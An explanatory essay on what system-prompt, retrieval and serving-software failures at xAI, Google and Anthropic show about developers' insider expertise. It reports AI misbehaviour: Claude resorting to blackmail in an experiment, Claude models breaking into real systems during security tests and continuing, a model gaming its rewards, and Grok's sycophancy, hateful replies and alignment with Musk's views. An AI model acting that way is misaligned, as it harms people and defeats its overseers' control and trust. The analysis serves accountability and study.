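# What system-prompt and configuration failures show about AI developers' insider expertise

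## The claim that safety rules need people who train frontier models

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current level of capability. Examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and xAI, which makes Grok. Governments consult these companies when drafting AI rules, and the companies also write their own safety policies. Both practices rest on the belief that people who have trained a frontier model know things outsiders cannot easily learn, and that rules drafted without them will miss real dangers or require the impossible. Critics reply that these companies are repeatedly surprised by their own products.

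Several of those surprises began outside training. A chatbot is a trained model surrounded by layers of text and software, and a change to one of those layers can make the chatbot behave badly even when the model is unchanged. What can be learned from a failure about the people behind the product therefore depends partly on where the failure began.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

When a user asks a chatbot who won yesterday's election, the answer comes from a model whose training began months before the vote. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text through a neural network and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the network predicts well how a text will continue. The resulting base model can continue a news story or a quarrel in almost any voice, but it doesn't reliably answer questions.

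Post-training gives it that habit. The developer first trains the model on example answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and a person or a program scores each attempt. The score is the reward signal, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In its 2023 strategy statement, *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic wrote that some of this later training probably has surprising side effects, and that its outcome depends heavily on what the model absorbed in pretraining. The company later saw an example of that dependence when Claude resorted to blackmail in an experiment. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company said the behaviour probably came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on its own survival, and that post-training at the time had made it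 neither worse nor better.

The model's weights are fixed by election day, so it cannot have learned the result in training. When a user sends a question, the operator, meaning whoever runs the product, places a system prompt before it. This text, usually hidden from the user, gives the model details such as the date, a tone to take and subjects to avoid. Retrieval adds outside text, here news pages or social media posts. The model processes all of this with the question, so a stray sentence in the system prompt or a hostile post among the search results can sway the answer.

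The harness is the program that manages the model's context, tools and settings. For example, it controls how much of an earlier conversation stays in the model's context. The serving software then runs the model's weights on the company's chips. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the serving software picks one using a partly random rule, repeating until the answer is complete. Product defaults are settings that most people never change, such as which model a user gets and how long it reasons before replying.

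| Layer | What the developer changes | Typical time for a change |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The weights, through a new run over a large body of text | Months |
| Post-training | The weights, through more examples and reinforcement learning | Days to months |
| System prompt | A passage of text | Minutes |
| Retrieval | Sources, filters and search rules | Minutes for a switch, days for new code |
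| Harness and product defaults | Settings and program code | Minutes for a setting, days for new code |
| Serving software | Program code and hardware set-up | Minutes to hours to restore an old version, longer to find a fault |

Repairs to training can take a lot of time even when engineers catch the fault early. In February 2026 Anthropic's engineers saw a model learning to game its rewards, threw away three days of reinforcement learning and resumed from an earlier copy. In April they stopped all changes to their production training tasks for about a month while they rebuilt the system, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

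A configuration failure is unwanted behaviour triggered by a change in prompt, retrieval, harness, serving software or product defaults while the weights stay the same. Companies use the word "misconfiguration" more loosely. Anthropic, for example, found misconfigured software in its training system that had caused a fraction of runs to train by accident on the model's written reasoning. Such a fault alters the weights, so it counts as a training failure. Distinguishing the two kinds of failure requires tests. An evaluation is a repeatable test of a model's or a product's behaviour, and an ablation removes one part at a time, such as a line of the system prompt, to measure its effect.

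### The claim as the companies first made it

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that a major reason for founding the company was the need to do safety research on frontier systems. It doubted that researchers could learn enough from small models, because large models differ in kind and change suddenly and unpredictably as they grow. It said that some of the worst dangers might appear only near human-level ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, which trains a model using an AI's feedback based on written principles. Anthropic also argued that researchers need to see how safety methods hold up as models grow, and that if future models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence will probably come only from work on large models.

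The company set a stricter condition in a footnote. It said that research on a model's inner workings, on fine-tuning and on reinforcement learning requires systems built in-house, not just rented access to a model. Besides doing this research, a safety-minded developer needs the "institutional knowledge to integrate the latest safety research into real systems", and needs to do so quickly.

That claim is about organisations, but in another footnote the staff come closer to claiming personal insight. They expected training computation to grow about a thousandfold over five years, compared with roughly 250-fold between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, and many of them felt that such a jump could bring human-level performance on most tasks. They called this an informed intuition and attributed it to their deep familiarity with the systems, adding that the underlying facts were available to anyone.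 They also said that most of the disagreement inside the company was about the intuition itself, so long experience with the same models had evidently not led the staff to the same forecast.

Informed intuition is one form of tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words. For example, an engineer may sense from the shape of a curve that a training run is going wrong, long before she could write a rule for spotting the problem. Training knowledge is a broader term for whatever people learn by training frontier models themselves, written down or not.

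Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a related case the same year in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for systems generally smarter than humans.) Altman called it a false dichotomy to discuss safety and capability separately, and wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. He also wanted safety progress to gain on capability progress. Much of the essay, though, is about learning from deployment. OpenAI would release successively stronger systems, watch what happened in the world and adjust quickly. That experience comes from running a product, so a botched prompt or setting is much more direct evidence about its value than about Anthropic's argument about research.

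### Restatements and revisions in 2026

Anthropic repeated the claim in February 2026 in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for handling catastrophic risks. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and responsible ones "would lose their ability to do safety research". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by GovAI, describes this as a collective action problem, since the level of risk depends on what every frontier developer does.

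In October Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's strategy against criticism from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints the exchange. The strategy is a "race to the top", in which a responsible company raises the standard for its whole industry. Amodei wrote that the forces behind this race are far more effective when that company is at the frontier. Calvin's complaints include a blunter comment from the company, that "you can't do safety from second place".

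In 2023 Anthropic argued mainly from absolute capability, because researchers needed models strong enough to show the dangers. Amodei's 2026 argument is about rank. A company that has fallen behind its rivals loses influence over them and, by the reasoning of the February policy, loses its research too. This argument is compatible with a slowdown if everyone slows together, which Amodei called for in September 2026. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) notes that Altman echoed him. OpenAI also held back a new model that month after it did badly in safety evaluations. Neither step reversed OpenAI's position, since Altman had already written in 2023 that OpenAI and its rivals would probably need to coordinate a slowdown at critical moments.

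According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril*, the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale still relies on the older idea that the company must make AI more powerful to make it safer.

### From research to rules

The claim that credible safety rules need people who have trained frontier models is about who should write the rules, while the claim that safety research needs frontier models is about laboratories. Anthropic did not make the first claim in the 2023 passage, where it promised to let an independent organisation evaluate its models. Altman likewise asked for independent audits before release, and for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run, release a model or withdraw one. Auditors and standard-setters need a great deal of information from developers, but they may not need to have been developers themselves.

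The case for involving people who train frontier models in safety research extends to safety rules only if training teaches them something the rule in question depends on, and they cannot pass it on through documents, testimony or access to their companies. The second condition may soon be tested. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reports that in September 2026 Amodei said Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access to its models as its employees have, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. If evaluators with that access can judge a company's safety practices well, much of what insiders know must be transferable. The evaluators would still lack the experience of having trained the models, so their work would make it easier to see how much that experience matters.

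Others have come closer to making this claim on the companies' behalf. In July 2023 Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described Anthropic as believing that leading on safety requires building advanced models. In practice, developers already do much of the rule-writing. Anthropic (2026) had hoped that policies like its own would become industry standards or inform legislation, and it counts California, New York and the European Union among the governments that now require developers to publish safety frameworks. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord mostly states what companies should do. Its one firm promise, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless.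 But There Is a Path Forward*, is that the signatories "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". Analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appear to be seeking to set the terms of their own safety protocols (PBS News, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*).

Anthropic's own policy is a fair example of rules written by insiders. The first version, from 2023, tied stricter safeguards to capability thresholds. By 2026 Anthropic conceded that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than its staff had expected, and that the science of evaluation could not settle whether some models had passed them. The old rules also gave the company a reason not to declare a threshold reached, since doing so would trigger costly measures or even a pause. GovAI lists this incentive among the reasons Anthropic rewrote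 the policy. The drafters' knowledge of how to train models did not prevent either problem. Outsiders might have foreseen the bad incentive, but they would probably have done no better on the ambiguity, which became clear only when people ran the tests on real models.

### The objection from surprise, and the reply

Critics of the insider claim can draw much of their evidence from the companies themselves. In an October 2025 statement for Anthropic, Amodei wrote that models learn from their data in ways nobody yet understands well, and that developers are "never fully in control of their outputs". In the prospectus, the company warns investors that models sometimes develop unexpected capabilities in training, which it may discover only after release and a serious incident. The Business Times highlighted this passage in *'Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity'*. The US congressman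 Greg Casar (2026) wrote to Amodei about incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, noting that the earliest had gone unnoticed for roughly three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

The claim that safety rules need people who train frontier models requires only that these people know more of what matters than people who don't train them. Developers never promised that they could predict how their models would behave. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that even the near-term behaviour of AI systems is very hard to predict, and gave the sudden changes in large models as a reason to work on such models.

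Defenders also reply that many of the surprises were configuration failures. xAI, for instance, blamed changes to Grok's prompts for some of the chatbot's worst episodes in 2025. On this account, the people who trained the model understood it well enough, and somebody else changed its instructions or the software around it.

A company has an obvious interest in blaming misconfiguration, and that diagnosis can be incomplete. Anthropic at first attributed the break-ins to a misconfigured test environment that had left the models connected to the internet. It told Congress in a letter that misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, best explained such incidents, and later backed away from the letter, according to Calvin's list. According to thezvi's summary, Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. At the end of August, Anthropic also named two faults in the models.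 They had explained away signs that the systems were real, and they were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The open connection let the models reach the outside world, but it doesn't explain why they carried on once they were there.

Many other failures do come only from the settings, and it is still unclear what kind of expertise they count against. They may reflect on a company's product engineering, the ordinary work of building and running software, or on its release discipline, meaning the reviews, tests, staged rollouts and authority to stop that govern what it ships. A company with excellent model trainers could still let one employee rewrite a system prompt without review, and its postmortem, the published account of what failed and what will change, would then contain little about training. But those trainers also shaped how the model responds to instructions. If they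 could not have predicted the effect of the employee's change, the failure may also be evidence about their knowledge of training.

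## Failures traced to system prompts and live search

When a user tags @grok under a post on X, Elon Musk's social network, xAI's chatbot Grok replies publicly in the thread. xAI steers these replies partly through the system prompt, and three times in 2025 a change to that prompt produced behaviour that the company had to explain. Its explanations are short but give some detail about how the changes happened, and one quotes the sentences that xAI blamed.

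### Two edits without approval

In February 2025, users asked Grok 3 to name the biggest spreader of misinformation on X and to show its reasoning. The reasoning included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to The Decoder (2025), this line was part of the chatbot's search instructions. Grok could therefore still retrieve such sources, but it was instructed to ignore them.

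Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's chief engineer, confirmed that the line was real. He said an employee had added it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", thinking it would help (Fortune, 2025). He also said that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk had played no part. xAI removed the line once users pointed it out, though it is unclear how long it had been in place. Babuschkin took the episode as a sign that "the system is working as it should", since xAI let users read its prompts and they had caught the problem. But users caught the line only after it was in use, and publishing a prompt does not stop an employee from editing it.

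Removing the line did not bring back Grok's earlier answers. In tests in April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The outlet suspected that xAI had other means of control, such as further training, but two months of new posts and articles in the search results could also have changed the answers. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for openness about such controls.

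At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt again, this time to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in replies about almost anything. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, describes a user who asked whether a baseball pitcher's reported pay was accurate and got an answer that never mentioned baseball. Grok replied to a video of a cat drinking water by discussing farm murders, and to a question about SpongeBob SquarePants by discussing the song "Kill the Boer". When people objected, Grok apologised and then brought up South Africa again. The Verge's *Grok's white genocide fixation caused by 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reported that the episode lasted a few hours.

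xAI published its explanation the next day. In the statement, which VentureBeat reprinted, the company blamed an "unauthorized modification" that violated its policies and circumvented its code review for prompts. It did not say who had made the edit or publish the inserted text. It promised to put its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review every change. It would also add checks to stop employees from altering the prompt without review, and set up a monitoring team to work around the clock.

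Some of the missing detail came from Grok's replies to several users, which said it had instructions to treat "white genocide" as real. Such replies have some value as evidence because a model can repeat the text of its system prompt, as Grok had done correctly in February. But a model has no comparable access to events inside the company, so Grok's output blaming "some rogue employee at xAI" probably just rephrased what people had already posted.

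Whoever made the edit seems to have misjudged its effect. In Newsday's report, an expert concluded that someone had hard-coded the response and mistakenly made it appear far more often than intended. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told 404 Media that models can react unpredictably to hidden instructions, especially when they conflict with others from the platform or the user. He said that if a new prompt was the cause, xAI had not tested it enough. Someone who makes an edit without review will usually skip testing too.

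The edit may have had a second unplanned effect. On 15 May Grok said it was "skeptical" that about six million Jews had died in the Holocaust, saying that numbers can be manipulated for political ends. The Decoder suggested this might be a by-product of the same edit, because the altered prompt reportedly included a general instruction to distrust "mainstream narratives". If so, an instruction written with South Africa in mind also affected Grok's answers on a subject its writer may never have considered. The evidence is thin, since the wording of that prompt came from Grok and xAI had not confirmed the connection. By 21 May the chatbot was relying on mainstream academic sources on both subjects.

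### July 2025: retired instructions return

The July failure began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when xAI changed some of the code that prepares the model's input. The company had apparently approved the update. Deprecated code, which programmers have marked for retirement but not yet removed, then added old instructions that xAI had not meant to use to @grok's prompt. Some concerned format, such as an instruction to leave out links. Others were for Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and "maximally based", which is internet slang for saying what one thinks no matter who objects.

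The next day Grok praised Hitler. A troll using the name Cindy Steinberg had written that children killed in a Texas flood were "future fascists". Grok responded that people with surnames like Steinberg "keep popping up in extreme leftist activism". When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler, and it also called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's staff noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July but did not switch @grok off on X until about 3:13 p.m., at least three hours later and some 16 hours after the update. xAI had promised a monitoring team in May.

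xAI blamed three of the retired lines, which the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) reproduced from its statement:

1. Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
2. "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response."
3. "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", and leave out information that the post already contains.

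The company said that the instruction to reflect the tone of a post led Grok to follow earlier posts in the thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused. It said the instructions also led Grok to set aside its "core values" on some questions to make its replies engaging. This account fits the exchange about historical figures, where the user was clearly trying to elicit the answer. It is less convincing for other replies, because Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that Grok sometimes produced Nazi references without any prompting.

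xAI found the three lines by ablation. An engineer who does this has to rerun each offending post many times with a given line missing, because a single good reply could be luck.

Removing system-prompt lines one at a time to find the cause of a fault can mislead an engineer. If two lines cause the fault only in combination, removing either one fixes it, so each appears to be the cause on its own. If either line is enough to cause the fault, removing one changes nothing because the other still causes it, and a careless engineer may wrongly conclude that neither is responsible. Ruling out these cases requires testing combinations of lines, and three lines have eight combinations, including all present and all absent. xAI reported that "multiple ablations and experiments" pointed to particular lines, but its statement gives no results for individual runs. The conclusion is believable, but nobody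 outside the company can check it from the statement.

xAI removed the whole block, not just the three sentences, along with the deprecated code, and rebuilt the surrounding system. It then replayed the posts and threads that had triggered the fault to confirm it was fixed, and said it had added monitoring tools and further steps before release.

Before July, xAI's stated routine was to test each new model alone, then connect it to @grok and test the whole system, including the prompt, against the kinds of people who post on X. The July update changed the surrounding code but not the model, so a routine built around new models could easily miss it. The new steps xAI added before release suggest that it recognized this gap.

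### How far the cause was independent of the model

xAI also made a broader claim in its statement. It wrote that the root cause was "independent of the underlying language model", a phrase that The Blaze also quoted. In one sense the evidence supports this well. The trouble started after a change to the code, the weights stayed the same, and xAI said that no other service using its models had the problem. By the definition of a configuration failure, this was one.

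The phrase could also mean that the model's training had nothing to do with the outcome, which the ablations cannot show. They vary the prompt on a single model, so they show which lines matter for that model. To learn how much the model matters, xAI would have had to test the same lines on a different one. A model that refused more consistently might have matched the tone of a hostile thread and still declined to praise Hitler.

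On 9 July, three days before xAI's statement, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please, which suggests that the model itself was partly at fault. A prompt can make a model eager to please, and the retired lines did encourage this, but post-training also affects how readily a model goes along with its users. The two explanations are compatible if the retired lines triggered the failure and the model's readiness to comply made the damage worse.

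The prompt contained other provocative text besides the retired lines. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI had added new instructions, which were visible in its published prompts. According to Fortune (2025), these included instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" views as long as they were substantiated. xAI deleted the instruction about "politically incorrect" views from Grok 3's prompt after the antisemitic posts, but did not include it among the three culprits.

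Outsiders could see only the public line, and many suspected it. The timing suggests it was not the sole cause, since it was in place by 6 July and Grok praised Hitler on 8 July, after the retired instructions were also in place. The public line could still have made things worse. The New York Times found in tests that Grok's answers moved to the right as xAI edited its prompts that summer, The Decoder reported. To separate the effect of the public line from that of the retired ones, xAI would need to add it to the ablation as a fourth line, which doubles the number of combinations to sixteen. xAI does not mention such a test in its statement.

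The public line soon came back. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the new prompt again encouraged politically incorrect claims if they rested on "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". The earlier version had also required substantiation, so the change was modest. xAI may have concluded that the line was safe without the retired instructions around it, or it may have wanted to keep the line and accepted some risk. Grok 4 had arrived in the meantime, so even a long period without incidents under the new prompt would reveal little about how the old line had affected Grok 3.

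The July failure also exposed a weakness in the remedies from May. xAI had promised that the public could review every prompt change, but Willison found that the first of the three blamed lines was missing from the company's published prompt history. xAI updated that history by hand, and it never included text that a program added while the product was running. Readers of the published prompt therefore saw an incomplete version without knowing it.

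### When the chatbot searches for itself

Retrieval can produce similar failures without anyone editing the prompt. A simple case occurred in May 2024, when Google began showing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results in the United States. One summary advised adding glue to pizza sauce to make the cheese stick, an idea from an old joke on the forum Reddit. Another recommended eating a small rock every day, which came from the satirical newspaper The Onion. Few serious pages discuss such questions, so the search system found jokes, and the model presented them as advice. Liz Reid, Google's head of search, announced limits on using satire and forum posts as sources and on showing summaries for nonsensical questions.

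In that design, the search system selected the pages and the model summarized them. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before answering, can now decide whether to search and what to search for, so a mistake can occur before the search returns any pages. Musk unveiled Grok 4, a model of this kind, on 9 July 2025, the day after xAI switched off @grok.

Users soon found that Grok 4 gave its surname as Hitler. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), Grok has no surname, so the model searched the internet when a user asked for one. The web was full of posts about the previous week's scandal, and the search found a viral meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The model treated the meme as information about itself and took its surname from it. Grok 3's output thus affected Grok 4's answer, although xAI had already deleted the instructions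 that produced that output.

A filter against satire might not have helped, because some of the pages were probably accurate reports of what Grok had said a week earlier. The mistake was to treat the web as an authority on the model's identity. xAI addressed this by adding a passage to the prompt telling Grok that outside sources on its identity, behaviour or preferences "cannot be trusted", and that it should avoid searching in such cases. xAI later added "even when asked", presumably because users could still get Grok to search by telling it to.

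The other failure was that Grok 4 often looked up Musk's opinion when users asked for its own on a contested subject. Willison asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and asked for a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts about Israel, Palestine, Gaza and Hamas, and cited his position in its reasoning. The news agency AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed that the model also consulted Musk's views when asked whether humanity should colonise Mars. It did not look up his views when asked about the best kind of mango.

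Nothing in the prompt told Grok 4 to search for Musk's views. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), the instructions for contentious subjects called for sources representing all parties. xAI said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, then recalled that it was Grok 4, built by xAI, and looked for what the company or Musk had said so that it could align itself with them. When asked "who should one" support instead of "who do you" support, Grok consulted a range of sources and set out arguments for and against in tables.

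The search tool let Grok act on this habit, but the habit lay in how the model reasoned about questions addressed to "you". xAI effectively acknowledged this on 13 July, when a developer wrote in a prompt comment that the behaviour was not the desired policy and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Two days later the company announced a prompt patch instructing Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Patching the prompt first was reasonable, since a prompt is much quicker to change than a model. But that did not make the problem a configuration failure, because it did not start with a changed setting.

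The surname error came partly from the model, because Grok 4 searched for its own name, but the damage depended on what was online that week. A month earlier, the same search would probably have returned something harmless.

### Permission and prediction

These incidents involve two kinds of failure. In a failure of permission, somebody changes a product without the approval that the company requires or should require. In a failure of prediction, a change affects the model's behaviour in a way that nobody responsible for the change foresaw. The two can occur together, as they did in May.

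A company can prevent failures of permission through access control. It restricts who can edit the live prompt, requires a second person to approve each edit, and records who changed what. Banks and hospitals use similar controls for their own software, and none of these controls requires knowing how a model learns. A reviewer who saw the May edit before it went live could have rejected it without any experience training models, simply by asking why Grok needed a prepared answer about South Africa.

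The three July lines would have been a much harder test for her. An instruction to reflect the tone of a post looks like ordinary style advice. To see the danger, she would have to imagine a hateful post and then judge whether the model would match its tone as instructed or refuse to join in, as it was trained to. Long experience with that particular model might help her answer this. Running the prompt on a few dozen hateful threads, as xAI did after the event, would also help.

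The July incident is less clear evidence of poor prediction than it first appears, because xAI did not know that the retired lines were in the prompt, so nobody there could have forecast their effect on 7 July. The immediate fault was that the company shipped an update without checking what text would reach the model. People at xAI had evidently considered the lines suitable at some earlier point, but they may have been judging them for an earlier model.

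The investigation is better evidence of how well the staff could predict the model's behavior. By then they had the complete instructions and the offending replies, yet they still relied on experiments to identify which lines were responsible. Careful engineers test even a guess they feel sure of, so the experiments don't prove that the staff were baffled. But they do suggest that knowledge of the model had not given the staff a dependable way to predict a prompt's effects by reading it.

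| Failure in 2025 | How long it lasted | Did someone bypass approval? | Did the model behave as the text intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February: instruction about Musk and Trump | Unclear | Yes, according to xAI | Yes, as far as anyone could tell |
| May: South Africa edit | A few hours | Yes, according to xAI | No, it raised the subject everywhere |
| July: retired instructions | About 16 hours | No sign of it | No, it matched hateful posts |
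| July: Grok 4's searches for Musk's views | Under a week before the prompt patch | No, nobody had edited a prompt | No, the prompt asked for all sides |

The February case is the closest to a pure failure of permission. The instruction was objectionable because the model followed it. In the May case, the size of each fault depends on what the editor intended, which xAI did not publish. If the editor wanted Grok to mention South Africa only when users asked about it, the prediction of how Grok would respond was badly wrong. If the aim was to fill X with the subject, the prompt worked and the only failure was one of permission.

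A company has some reason to prefer explaining a failure as an unauthorised change, because that blames a breach of the rules and the obvious remedy is a tighter procedure. In February Babuschkin said that a single employee had made the change without asking anyone. The May statement said only that an unauthorised change had got round code review, not whether one person or several had made it. Neither account explains how anyone could change a public chatbot's instructions without approval, and by May the company already knew from the February incident that this could happen.

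### Grok after July 2025

Later failures brought fewer explanations of this kind. In November 2025 Grok began to praise Musk extravagantly, with claims such as that he was fitter than LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that Musk attributed this to adversarial prompting, meaning that users had worded their questions to produce it. This explanation involves neither a changed setting nor an employee. It resembles his complaint in July that Grok was too eager to please, but it doesn't explain why the model was still so easy to lead.

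By January 2026 the main complaint about Grok was that it had produced sexualised images of real people without their consent, some of them underage teenagers. In November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, over the images (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). SpaceX had by then bought xAI and renamed it twice, first as SpaceXAI and then, in October, as SpaceXSI, according to the Russian-language article *Теперь не SpaceXAI, а SpaceX Super Intelligence. Разработчиков Grok переименовали* (2026).

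In its filing for a share sale, SpaceX told investors that Grok products such as the "Spicy" image mode and the "Unhinged" voice mode are designed to be less reserved, and listed them among its risks (PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes the passage). The company approved these modes, so permission has not failed when one of them causes offence, and the result is hard to call a surprise because the company had already warned its investors about it.

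The 2026 case closest to a configuration diagnosis involved Grok Build, a tool that writes and edits software. In July a security researcher found that it was sending the company far more of its customers' code than its tasks required. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that in one test the tool uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a job that needed 192 kilobytes, about 26,000 times as much. The uploads appeared to stop soon after the researcher published the findings, although users had installed no update, so the company had evidently changed a setting on its own servers.

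SpaceXAI then said that it had turned off default retention of customers' code on 12 July and would delete what it had kept. It also published the tool's source code (Willison, 2026). The announcement dealt with the storage of data but did not explain why the tool had uploaded so much in the first place. CyberInsider added that the company had issued no advisory on what it had collected, how many customers it had affected or how long it had stored their data. There is no sign that the model was at fault. The problem seems to lie in the software around it, where ordinary engineers could have found it by measuring the traffic.

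In August 2026 Grok started sending some users nonsense. McKay (2026) reports in *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* that one person who asked for a PDF received a string of unrelated words that mentioned planets and cheese, and another found that Grok's source links led to websites about reinforcement learning. The problem was most noticeable in Grok Lite. Replies often began sensibly and then became incoherent. The reports had stopped by Friday of that week.

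TecnoAndroid's *Grok impazzisce sul web* reports that xAI gave no technical cause and that the only explanation came from Grok itself, which described a "rare temporary generation glitch". That description is very weak evidence, because a model can repeat an instruction from its prompt but cannot inspect the machines that run it. The article also reports that the fault seemed to affect the website but not the mobile apps, which is more useful. If both used the same model, the weights were probably sound, and the fault lay somewhere in the software between the model and the browser.

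## Failures traced to serving software and product settings

In late August 2025, Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer. Grok had a similar fault a year later, when it began sending users strings of stray words. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains the Claude fault and two others. Seven months later, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which explains three changes that caused problems in Claude Code, the company's tool for writing and editing software. All six problems arose outside the model's weights.

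| Fault | Began | Repaired | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | From 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September | Sonnet 4 |
| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 28 August for Opus, 2 September for Sonnet | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August 2025 (Anthropic gives both dates) | 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 |
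| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Erased reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Word limit in the system prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are the small, medium and large versions of Claude.

### Wrong servers and stray characters

In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing some servers for conversations of up to a million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. From 5 August a routing error sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to these servers even though the requests were short, which made the answers worse. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across machines, and unintentionally misrouted many more requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

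About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Even a low error rate can affect many people if they send enough messages. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 would have about a 30% chance of at least one error. The actual errors were not independent because the routing was "sticky": once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-up messages usually went there too. One user could therefore get many poor answers in a row while a colleague saw nothing wrong.

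An average benchmark score is a poor way to find such a fault. At the original misrouting rate, the average would have fallen by less than one percentage point even if every misrouted request had received a wrong answer. Anthropic also failed to connect a jump in complaints on 29 August with that day's load-balancing change, which looked routine. It has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers, so that the tests go through the same routing as customers' requests.

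Ordinary software engineering would have been enough to prevent the error. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes a programmer, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic checks on single pieces of code). A unit test could have sent a short request through the router and checked where it arrived. Anthropic did not explain why servers set up for long conversations answered short ones badly. The people who trained Sonnet 4 might know, but nobody needed that explanation to see that requests were going to the wrong servers.

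The Thai and Chinese characters came from a faulty configuration that Anthropic deployed on 25 August to servers using TPUs, Google's AI chips. An optimisation meant to save time occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear. In code, this could cause an obvious syntax error. By Willison's count, Opus 4.1 was degraded for 56.5 hours. Customers who reached Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services did not have the problem, which is good evidence that the weights were sound. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its release process, which is easy to write once somebody has thought of the failure.

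### How the most probable word went missing

The compiler bug was much harder to find. Claude's serving software picks each token by top-p sampling, which excludes improbable tokens to avoid nonsensical output. It ranks the candidates by probability, keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and draws one of them at random. Claude is too large for a single chip, so the probabilities are spread over many chips, which have to exchange data to rank the candidates.

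In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU version occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Temperature controls randomness, and at zero the software should always choose the most probable token. The engineers added a workaround for that case.

They later traced the fault to rounding. The model computed its probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit number format, but the chip's processor works natively with more precise 32-bit numbers. The compiler, which translates engineers' code into instructions for the chip, could by default carry out some steps at the higher precision. Steps that should have agreed on the most probable token could then disagree. In a simplified example, suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.4010, which bf16 rounds to about 0.4004. If one step sets the cutoff at 0.4010 and another compares the rounded probability with it,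 the token falls below the cutoff and is dropped.

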